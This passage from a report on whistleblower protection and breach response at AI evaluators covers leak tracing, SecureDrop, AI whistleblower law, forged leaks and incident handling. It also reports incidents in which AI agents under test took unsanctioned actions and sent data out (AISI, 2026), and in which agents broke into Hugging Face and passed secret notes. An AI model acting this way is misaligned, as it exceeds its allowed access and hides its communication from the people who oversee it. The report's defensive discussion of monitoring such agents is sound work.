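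The case of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, shows how printing and email records can together identify a source. In 2017 she printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. According to the FBI, an audit found that six people had printed the report, and that only Winner had emailed the news site from her work computer.

Network records can also expose a whistleblower. In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined a hospital in Perugia €40,000 because its systems recorded which employees had visited its whistleblowing site. Even if the reports had been encrypted, the hospital would still have known whom to suspect. The engineer should therefore use her own device on a network that her employer does not run.

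If she attaches the report, the file may contain her username or the time she downloaded it. Many colour printers add tiny yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date. If each reader was given a differently worded copy, a method evaluators use to trace stolen test sets, the wording could also identify her. She can avoid some of these risks by retyping the important passage, but a retyped passage is weaker evidence than the original.

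Many companies buy their reporting system from an outside supplier, which also holds messages from sources at all its other customers. A hacker who breaks into the supplier gets names from many companies at once, and the engineer cannot check the supplier's security. The Italian authority fined the hospital's software supplier as well as the hospital.

The case file is harder to protect because investigators have to use it. Even without a name, it may contain enough detail to identify her. Suppose 40 employees have opened the altered report, and the file records that the source joined after January, works in London and attended a certain meeting. If each fact fits a quarter of the staff and the facts are unrelated, each of the other 39 readers has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all three. There is then a 54% chance that the engineer is the only reader who does.

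Some employers try to identify the source. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, told the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter about somebody he had hired. The team failed, but British regulators still fined Staley £642,430 in 2018. Anyone a report concerns, and anyone who works for them, should therefore have no access to the case file.

Finally, the investigator may undo the earlier precautions by emailing a summary to colleagues. The GRU found test results in a mailbox at the US Anti-Doping Agency, and it could have found an informant's name there too. Recipients can also expose a source while trying to check a document. The Intercept gave the US government a copy of Winner's report to confirm that it was genuine, and investigators saw from creases in the copy that somebody had printed the report and carried it out. A recipient who needs to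 check a document should describe its contents without handing over the file.

### How SecureDrop works

SecureDrop is a free program for receiving documents from anonymous sources. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American non-profit organisation, maintains it, and news organisations run it on their own servers, so no outside supplier holds the messages. A regulator could do the same. A submission works as follows:

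1. The source opens the site in Tor Browser, which sends traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers called relays. The first relay knows the source's network address but not which site she wants. On the site's side, another chain hides the server's location, so neither end learns the other's address.
2. The site gives her a codename made of several random words. She needs no email address, phone number or username, and anyone who learns the codename can read the replies to her.
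3. She types a message or uploads a file. The server encrypts it with the recipient's public key before storing it. The matching private key, which can decrypt it, is not on the server.
4. The recipient downloads the encrypted file, copies it to a USB stick and carries it to a second computer that has never been online. That computer holds the private key and opens the file.
5. The recipient leaves a reply on the server. The source comes back with her codename, reads it, answers if she wants to and deletes it.

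The offline computer also protects the recipient. A state could upload a document containing malware, but the malware could not send data out from a machine with no network connection. It might still spread back to a connected computer on the USB stick, so recipients need strict rules about what they copy from the offline machine.

Encrypting reports on the server stops someone who steals its disk from reading them, but an intruder who controls the running server can read new reports before it encrypts them. The organisation therefore has to guard and update the server even though it keeps no readable reports there.

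Tor hides what a person is doing online but not the fact that they are using Tor. In December 2013, a Harvard student sent bomb threats through Tor. Investigators looked for people who had used Tor on the university's Wi-Fi around that time and found the student, who confessed. The same search would work against a whistleblower using Tor on an office network. A state that can monitor much of the internet can also try to identify Tor users by comparing the timing of traffic entering and leaving the Tor network. German journalists reported in 2024 that police had identified a Tor user this way, though it had taken long surveillance of a single target.

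### Hotlines, messaging apps and meetings

SecureDrop takes effort from both the source and the recipient, and a source who finds it too difficult may fall back on ordinary email. The table compares it with three easier channels. The ratings are judgements and assume that the source uses her own device away from work.

| Channel | Against an employer | Against a state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
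| SecureDrop | Strong | Fairly strong | Malware on the source's computer; a recipient who breaks the rules |
| Commercial hotline | Medium | Weak | The supplier's records, and the employer's influence over its supplier |
| Encrypted messaging app | Strong | Medium | Spyware on either phone |
| Meeting in person | Strong if nobody sees it | Weak if the state already watches either person | The recipient learns who the source is |

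A hotline run by an outside supplier can work for a complaint about a manager whom the developer is willing to investigate, but it works less well for one about the chief executive, because the developer pays the supplier and receives the reports. A foreign intelligence service would probably also find the supplier easier to break into than the developer.

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, stores very little about its users. When an American grand jury demanded one user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. However, messages remain readable on the sender's and recipient's phones. Google reported in February 2025 that hackers aligned with Russia were tricking people into scanning QR codes that linked their Signal accounts to the hackers' devices, which then received every new message. Sources and recipients should check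 their lists of linked devices and set messages to delete themselves.

Meeting in person leaves no message for anyone to steal, but it can leave travel bookings, camera footage and location data showing two phones in the same café at the same time. Meetings work best when nobody suspects either person yet, which may not be true of a well-known investigator of AI companies.

A messaging app on a private phone is probably enough for a source who fears only her employer, and it is easier to use correctly than SecureDrop. SecureDrop is worth the extra effort when the report would interest a government.

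### Channels open to AI workers

AI companies have given their staff reasons to doubt internal reporting. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed the warnings because they did not want to delay releases, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An encrypted channel would not have helped those employees, because their warnings had already reached the executives.

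Leaving can also be expensive. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The paper also cites a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that this uncertainty discourages her former colleagues from speaking.

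In November 2025, the European Commission opened a tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office in any official EU language. The Commission promises confidentiality and certified encryption, and says the office can send questions and progress updates without learning the source's name. Since 2 August 2026, EU whistleblower law has explicitly protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation at work. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but European employment law may give her little protection if an American company dismisses her.

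California's SB 53 requires large developers to set up an internal process for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also give a summary to its directors and officers, except those the report accuses. The law sets no technical standard for the channel, so a web form on the company's network might comply even though the network could reveal who filled it in. The quarterly summaries also show more people the details of each case.

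SB 53's special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks, not to contractors or to colleagues in other teams who notice a problem. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law for protecting warnings about danger only when the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. But the law also protects reports that a company has violated it, including by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer with the altered score might therefore have a case even if the model never hurts anyone.

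Independent groups can advise a source before she chooses a channel. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put questions to outside experts anonymously and without handing over confidential material. Psst, an American non-profit, offers an encrypted online safe where technology workers can leave information while they decide what to do. The Signals Network arranges legal and psychological help. These groups are useful partly because a source can learn whether her worry is serious without making a report. But they are small, and a list of the people who have asked them for advice would interest both employers and intelligence services.

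### The American bill

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill went to the committee responsible for labour matters (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), and 22 groups asked that committee's chairman to support it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

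In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and there appears to be no record of a vote since. In June Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Nothing public shows that the amendment has become law.

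Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Grassley will lose his chairmanship, but his Democratic co-sponsors will be in the majority and could reintroduce the bill.

The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let foreign entities steal AI technology. An employee who warned that her company kept dangerous transcripts on a badly protected server might be protected. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue in federal court for their job back, double back pay and damages, according to Whistleblower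 Network News. Employees could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

It is less clear whether the bill would cover contractors, who do much of the work in AI testing. Legal 500 lists independent contractors among the people it covers, whereas Sayidali and colleagues say the defence-bill version improved on the bill by including them.

A separate federal proposal, drafted by two members of the House of Representatives, would override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to one sponsor's office, the proposal would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, but if the final version has no equivalent to the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires, workers in California could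 lose that channel.

All these laws help a source after an employer has punished her, but they cannot stop a foreign government from finding out who she is.

### False channels and planted reports

A government that wants to find unhappy AI employees can invite them to write to a fake whistleblower channel, such as a copy of a regulator's reporting page or an invented support group. The hackers who impersonated Anthropic staff and White House officials in 2026 already had the necessary skills. A frightened employee who has told nobody her plans will find it hard to ask a colleague whether a site is genuine.

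SecureDrop addresses offer some protection against impersonation because their 56 characters are derived from the server's public key. Nobody can forge a whole address, but an attacker can generate keys until the first few characters match, and many people check only those. Matching eight characters takes about 32⁸ attempts (1.1 trillion), or around 15 hours at an assumed 20 million attempts per second. Sources should compare the whole address with the one on the organisation's website and in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's directory.

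A sympathetic person can be more persuasive than a website. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020, set up a fake consulting firm for Chinese intelligence. He received more than 400 CVs, and prosecutors said 90% came from American military and government staff with security clearances. He looked for people with money troubles or grievances at work and paid some of them to write reports, without saying who would read the reports. An AI researcher who has just lost an argument about safety would be a good target for the same approach.

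A whistleblower can protect herself by choosing whom to contact, because a stranger who approaches her first may be targeting her. Her first message should ask a question and contain no secrets. She should end contact if the recipient offers money, or asks about model designs when her complaint is about safety.

Governments and rivals can also use a genuine channel to send false reports. A forged memo about a hidden test result could delay a competitor's model for months, and it would be more convincing if it contained real names and project titles from stolen emails. Sending many false reports would do damage even if nobody believed them. If each takes two days to check, 500 of them use up 1,000 working days, and a genuine report may wait in the queue. Refusing anonymous reports would be a poor solution, because sources like the engineer would stay silent and a state agent could still report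 under an invented name.

### Checking a report without exposing the source

Rodchenkov gave up his anonymity, which made his account much easier to check. Experts could compare it with marks on the bottles, and Russian athletes' lawyers could question him. But he has had to live in hiding, and few employees would accept that to make a report more convincing.

Two-way anonymous contact lets an investigator question a source without learning her name. Suppose one report in five is genuine, and the investigator asks about an unpublished detail that 90% of real insiders but only 10% of impostors would get right. A correct answer raises the chance that the report is genuine from 20% to 69%. A correct answer to a second, unrelated question of the same kind raises it to 95%.

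Like the three facts in the case file, every answer can also narrow the search for the source. The best questions are those that hundreds of employees could answer but outsiders could not, such as what an executive announced at a staff meeting. The name of the person who sat next to the source at that meeting would prove more, but it might identify her at once.

Hackers who have read a developer's internal messages could also answer many such questions. Correct answers are therefore a good reason to investigate, but an investigator should not treat them as proof of wrongdoing. Proof has to come from records that the source does not control. For example, if an evaluator had posted a hash of its original report, the engineer could send the regulator the file and its random value, and the regulator could confirm that the file was the original without asking the developer. This would work only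 if the engineer's copy had no tracing marks, since any difference changes the hash.

The AI Office can also demand documents from a developer, but a request for a single score would reveal that someone had reported it. The office could instead ask for the records of ten evaluations, including the suspicious one, or ask several developers for the same kind of record. Either approach takes more staff time and gives the regulator more sensitive files to protect.

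A source may stop replying without warning because she has lost her codename or become frightened, and the investigator will not know which. The investigator should therefore use the first reply to ask which records would prove her claim and who holds them, so that the investigation can continue if she never logs in again.

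## Responding to a breach or a forged leak

A source may also stop replying because somebody else has been reading the messages. An organisation that suspects this, or fears that somebody has taken its test questions or results, has seven jobs:

1. Detect the intruder.
2. Contain the damage by closing every route in and stopping data from leaving.
3. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs or wipes a machine.
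4. Establish what the intruder read and what the intruder changed.
5. Tell the people and organisations affected.
6. Replace what is lost, such as a test set that no longer works.
7. Restore confidence in the results, including those the intruder never touched.

The jobs overlap. A source in danger should hear about the breach within hours, even if nobody knows yet what the intruder read. A forged document also needs a response long before the investigation ends.

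### An hour to contain, three days to notice

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the first steps of a breach response in unusual detail. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its testing systems, and within minutes the team running the test was reviewing the activity. The AI agents under test, rather than a foreign state, were the cause. They had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

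But the agents had started on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice and one hour to act. It admits that it found the activity afterwards through general monitoring, and that it had no purpose-built system for monitoring the test as it ran.

A quiet human intruder could go undetected for much longer. The agents' traffic stood out, and AISI had transcripts of their work, so it could scan all 122 runs with software and have experts read them. A thief who logs in with a stolen password during working hours and opens a report may leave only one line in a log. Suppose an evaluator has 50 employees who each open 40 files a day. If its monitoring wrongly flags 1% of those 2,000 openings, staff get 20 false alarms a day, and the theft adds at most one more alarm.

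A decoy file is easier to watch. The evaluator can name it after an unreleased model and tell staff never to open it, so any opening is worth investigating. But a thief who knows which report to take won't open the decoy. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an agent's out-of-scope actions during a test. That should work better for agents, whose permitted actions AISI can define in advance, than for a mailbox, where a spy reads messages just as an employee does.

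Other organisations have found intruders by luck or through outsiders. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, discovered its 2020 breach because an employee's account was logging in at odd hours, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). The hackers had got past the account's two-step login. Unnamed sources told a newspaper that Russian intruders had been inside for more than a month, according to Engadget.

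In 2017 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD reportedly spotted hackers in the systems of the Dutch police, who were investigating the downing of flight MH17. DutchNews.nl's *Russian hackers accessed Dutch police system in 2017* (2021) notes that neither organisation would confirm this. A source quoted by NL Times said it was unclear how long the hackers had been there or whether they had taken data. OpenAI, too, apparently learned that its agents had broken into another company only when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

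An evaluator should publish an address for security warnings and make sure someone checks it at weekends. It should also keep its logs for longer than an intruder is likely to stay. If it deletes logs after 30 days and finds an intruder who has been inside for 40 days, it can't reconstruct the first ten, which may include the original theft.

### Containment and evidence

On the day WADA learned of the ADAMS intrusion, it deactivated dormant accounts and every account created for the Rio Games. Closing them one at a time could have let the hackers switch to another. According to WADA's October 2016 statement, republished by the International Paralympic Committee, the agency formed a response team that included IT, legal and communications staff, and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. By 5 October, Mandiant had finished more than 90% of its analysis and found no theft of ADAMS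 data beyond the Rio account.

Meanwhile, someone impersonating WADA's deputy director general emailed some ADAMS users to say that WADA's president wanted to speak to them about the cyberattacks. People expect urgent emails after a breach, which makes false ones easier to believe. A genuine notice should contain no login link and should ask people to call a number they already have.

The response team should communicate through separate accounts on clean devices, or by telephone, because an intruder with access to the organisation's email can read any plans sent through it.

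Switching off an infected computer stops the intruder but erases its memory, which may hold the intruder's programs and passwords. Investigators usually prefer to disconnect the computer from the network, copy its memory and then its disk. They can record a hash of each copy and give it to the police, so that they can later show the copies haven't been changed. They can't copy the memory of a secure enclave, so the evaluator has to rely on whatever the enclave logged elsewhere.

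Investigators may want to watch an intruder for a few days to find every way they are getting in. That can be reasonable if the intruder already has the test's answer key and can reach nothing else, but it is a bad idea if the same login opens a whistleblower's file, since each extra hour could expose her.

To establish what the intruder read, the team lists every file the stolen account could open and removes one only if logs held on another machine show that nobody opened it. To find changes, the team can compare each file with a hash or copy made before the break-in. EMA reported that its breach was limited to one IT application, so companies with documents elsewhere could infer that they were probably safe.

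### Leaks that mix true and false

In its October statement, WADA also warned that "not all data released by Fancy Bear" accurately reflected the contents of ADAMS, but it did not say which records were wrong or how they came to be wrong. Baldwin reported for Reuters that some data had been changed, which is a little stronger than WADA's wording. WADA was still examining the extent of the problem and asked anyone affected to report inaccuracies. This was sensible, because athletes know which medicines they have taken. But an athlete who wanted to correct a false diagnosis in public might have had to reveal the true one.

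On 9 December 2020, while reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. In January 2021 somebody published about 900 pages online, including emails between senior officials. On 15 January EMA announced that the hackers had "manipulated" some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Ten days later it explained that individual emails were authentic, but that the hackers had selected and combined data from different users, made screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added titles. Two of the titles were "Astonishing fraud Evil Pfizer!!" and "BIG DATA SCAM of Pfizer's vaccines", according to *The European Medicines Agency’s COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021).

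The most worrying content was genuine. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), published in the medical journal BMJ, describes an email about the share of intact mRNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, which had fallen from about 78% in batches made for clinical trials to about 55% in batches made for sale. EMA raised two "major objections" with Pfizer. According to a later email, the newest batches were back at 70 to 75%, and the agency authorised the vaccine on 21 December. The hackers could therefore present a real problem, which the reviewers were already dealing with, as fraud.

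EMA's first description was too broad. Someone who read on 15 January that hackers had manipulated the emails might reasonably have concluded that the figures were false. By the end of the month, that reader would have learned that the emails were real, and might have trusted the agency less than if it had said so at once. Patnaik and Hordijk report that on the morning of the announcement, a spokesperson was still refusing to verify the documents.

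The leak may have done little damage. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analyst's note from the Dutch Ministry of Health, found that the story had spread among conspiracy theorists but attracted little attention elsewhere. Dutch willingness to be vaccinated was rising. The note covers only one country and the first weeks, and its writer thought the hackers might release more when EMA approved the next vaccine.

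### Correcting a forgery without publishing the original

According to the same Dutch note, journalists asked EMA for proof of the manipulation, and the agency reportedly refused because of the police investigation. Even without the investigation, EMA would have had to reveal what was in several mailboxes to prove that somebody had assembled a misleading file from them.

An AI evaluator could face a worse version of this if hackers published its 40-page report on a model's ability to attack networks, with three pages altered to make it look as though the evaluator hid a failure. If the evaluator denounces only those three pages, it confirms that the other 37 are real, and they may contain a working attack. If it calls the whole document unreliable, it repeats EMA's mistake. If it says nothing, the accusation goes unanswered. Publishing the original would settle the dispute, but it would also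 reveal what the three altered pages really said and confirm the rest.

If the evaluator published a separate hash commitment for each page before the leak, it can reveal one genuine page and show that it matches its commitment, while keeping the rest of the report secret. The evaluator can also commit to the headline score separately in advance, since a forger is likely to change the score and few people need the rest of the page. If a forged page replaces one that is too dangerous to publish, an outside expert can check the original against its commitment and tell the public whether the disputed score or warning is genuine.

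A forger can get around commitments by publishing an invented email or draft instead of an altered report. The evaluator never committed to that document, and the lack of a code doesn't prove it is fake, because real emails have no code either. Commitments also would not have answered the EMA leak, because the individual emails were authentic but their selection and titles were deceptive. The best response would have been to publish the full exchange, or at least an early summary of the problem and how the agency had resolved it. Brook Baker, a law professor whom Patnaik and Hordijk interviewed, called openness about such reviews critical to public acceptance of vaccines. If EMA had published its questions about mRNA with the company's answers, the public would already have known about the issues in the emails.

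Commitments also have a drawback. A thief who steals a report and its random values can prove that the report is real, so the evaluator can no longer cast doubt on it. That is fair when the report shows misconduct, but it also helps someone selling a dangerous method convince a buyer that it is genuine. Evaluators should store the random values on a different system from the files, so that a thief with a stolen email login can't get them.

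### Recovery after each kind of loss

If an intruder may have copied a test set, the evaluator has to replace every question that the stolen account could open. It must also tell other organisations that use the same questions, or they will go on producing unreliable scores. Scores still stand for models that finished training before the intruder first had access. Scores for later models need a warning until those models have been tested on the new questions. The evaluator shouldn't delete or publish the old questions, because they can help detect contamination in later models.

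If somebody may have altered results, the evaluator should first check those that support a release decision, especially scores just below a danger threshold, where a small change could have moved the score across the line. If the intruder could edit a folder of 40 results, checking them against earlier hashes might clear most of them in an afternoon. Where a hash is missing or doesn't match, staff can rebuild the scoring machine from a clean copy and then mark the transcripts again. The rebuild has to come first because altered scoring code could reproduce the same wrong score. Staff need to rerun the model only if the transcripts are also in doubt. If the developer has already acted on a doubtful score, the evaluator needs to tell it on the first day, before the checking is complete.

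When a thief learns of a weakness in a model's safeguards, the team that can repair it needs the details at once, through a channel the thief can't read. The developer can restrict the affected feature or monitor its use more closely until the repair is ready. Other companies need a warning too if the same method might work on their models. If the thief has learned of a flaw in ordinary software, the evaluator should tell the software's maker. If the thief has a method for making a chemical weapon, the evaluator can only tell the government, which may be able to watch for purchases of the materials and tighten controls on them.

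The organisation should warn an exposed whistleblower before any public announcement, preferably by a route separate from the breached channel. It should tell her exactly what the intruder saw, because a stolen home address and a stolen work email call for different precautions. It may have to pay for a lawyer, new devices or somewhere else to live. It should also keep her name out of the incident report, which many people will see.

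An anonymous source is harder to reach, since the organisation may be able to contact her only through the compromised system. The organisation can post a public notice for anyone who used the channel between certain dates, but her employer may also see it and start looking for someone who reported in that period. Even so, her need for the warning outweighs the organisation's interest in hiding the breach.

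After replacing files, an organisation still has to persuade people to trust them. AISI is auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed. It also said it intended METR to carry out an independent review, though the two were still discussing the scope when AISI published. EMA could point out that official laboratories in EU member states independently check every batch of vaccine, so the quality of a batch did not depend on what was in the stolen emails. A second institute's test of the same AI model can provide a similar independent check.

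### The OpenAI breach that stayed private

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI because, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*, the hacker had taken no customer or partner data. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, according to CryptoSlate. All these accounts draw on a July 2024 New York Times report that relied on unnamed sources.

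OpenAI had plausible reasons not to announce the breach publicly. Customers had nothing to change or repair, and an announcement would have told other hackers that the forum was worth attacking. But these reasons do not explain why the company did not tell the FBI, which it could have done in confidence. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods or servers from another case, which would have tested the company's belief that no government was involved. That belief did not reassure some employees, who, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, worried that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries could too.

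The breach also did not stay secret. It became public 15 months later, and much of the story was about the failure to disclose it.

### What the law would require now

The EU and California have since created duties to report AI incidents, but these duties are poorly suited to the theft of test material. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) confirms. The voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The first report may be incomplete as long as it notes what is missing. The deadline for reporting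 most other serious harm is 15 days, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says this period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

California's reporting duty is narrower. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) points out that theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The table applies both sets of rules to a developer, and the entries marked "unclear" are judgements.

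| Stolen from a developer | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Report within five days | Report only if death or injury results |
| Test results and transcripts | Unclear; perhaps a serious cybersecurity breach | No specific duty |
| Held-out test set | Unclear; probably not, unless it is part of a larger breach | No specific duty |
| Whistleblower's identity | No specific duty; data protection law may apply | No specific duty |

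A repeat of the 2023 forum breach would probably fall outside California's rule. It is unclear whether it would count as serious in the EU, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. California's annual account of incidents will be anonymised and aggregated, according to Mayer Brown (2025), so the state's residents might not hear of a particular incident even if it is reported.

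These rules apply to developers, not to independent evaluators. An evaluator's contract should therefore require it to tell the developer within 24 hours of a suspected theft. The contract should also let the evaluator warn a regulator or an endangered person without asking the developer's permission, because the developer might want to keep its weaknesses secret.

The organisation should normally tell the police and the national cybersecurity agency at about the same time as the developer. It can wait to tell the public until it has closed the intruder's access, unless people need to protect themselves or a forgery is already circulating. AISI notified GitHub, the software-sharing site its agents had misused, before publishing its report, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left there. A complete investigation may take years, and if the organisation waits for it to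 finish, a thief can publish at any time and give the first account of what happened.

### How firmly to name a state

On 13 September 2016, the day it learned of the intrusion, WADA blamed a Russian espionage group, citing information from law enforcement. In a second release the next day, WADA (2016) asked the Russian government to help stop the attacks. In a longer statement in October, it referred to "Fancy Bear" but did not mention Russia. The American charges two years later support the original accusation, though no court has tried the accused officers on them.

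EMA did not say who was responsible. In March 2021 the newspaper De Volkskrant blamed both a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies, citing sources close to the investigation, according to Reuters' *Russian, Chinese hackers targeted Europe drug regulator* (2021). Outsiders had little other evidence. The Dutch health ministry's analyst noted that people suspected Russia because the files had appeared on RuTor, a Russian site, but anyone could have posted them there. Patnaik and Hordijk found that the files had also been posted on an English-language forum. The analyst thought an attempt to discredit a public authority was consistent with how states behave, but still wrote that nobody could say for certain who was responsible.

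It takes different evidence to show that a hacker used a particular account, that the hacker belongs to a known group, and that a government directs the group. An evaluator's own logs can usually support only the first claim. A security company may be able to support the second by comparing the malware and servers with those used in earlier attacks. The third often depends on secret intelligence. In 2025 the Dutch intelligence services wrote that a group they called Laundry Bear was "most likely" supported by the Russian state (The Moscow Times, *Pro-Russian Hackers Broke Into Police and NATO Networks, Dutch Intel Says*, 2025). An evaluator with fewer resources and only a few weeks of logs should express more doubt than they did.

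A private evaluator can publish the dates of a breach and the account and files affected without naming a government, and let an intelligence service or a prosecutor name one when the evidence is good enough. A state that nobody names faces no consequences for the attack, but a wrong accusation could discredit the evaluator's test results as well as its account of the breach. AI evaluators also have to rule out their own agents before they accuse anyone, since models under test caused the July 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and AISI.
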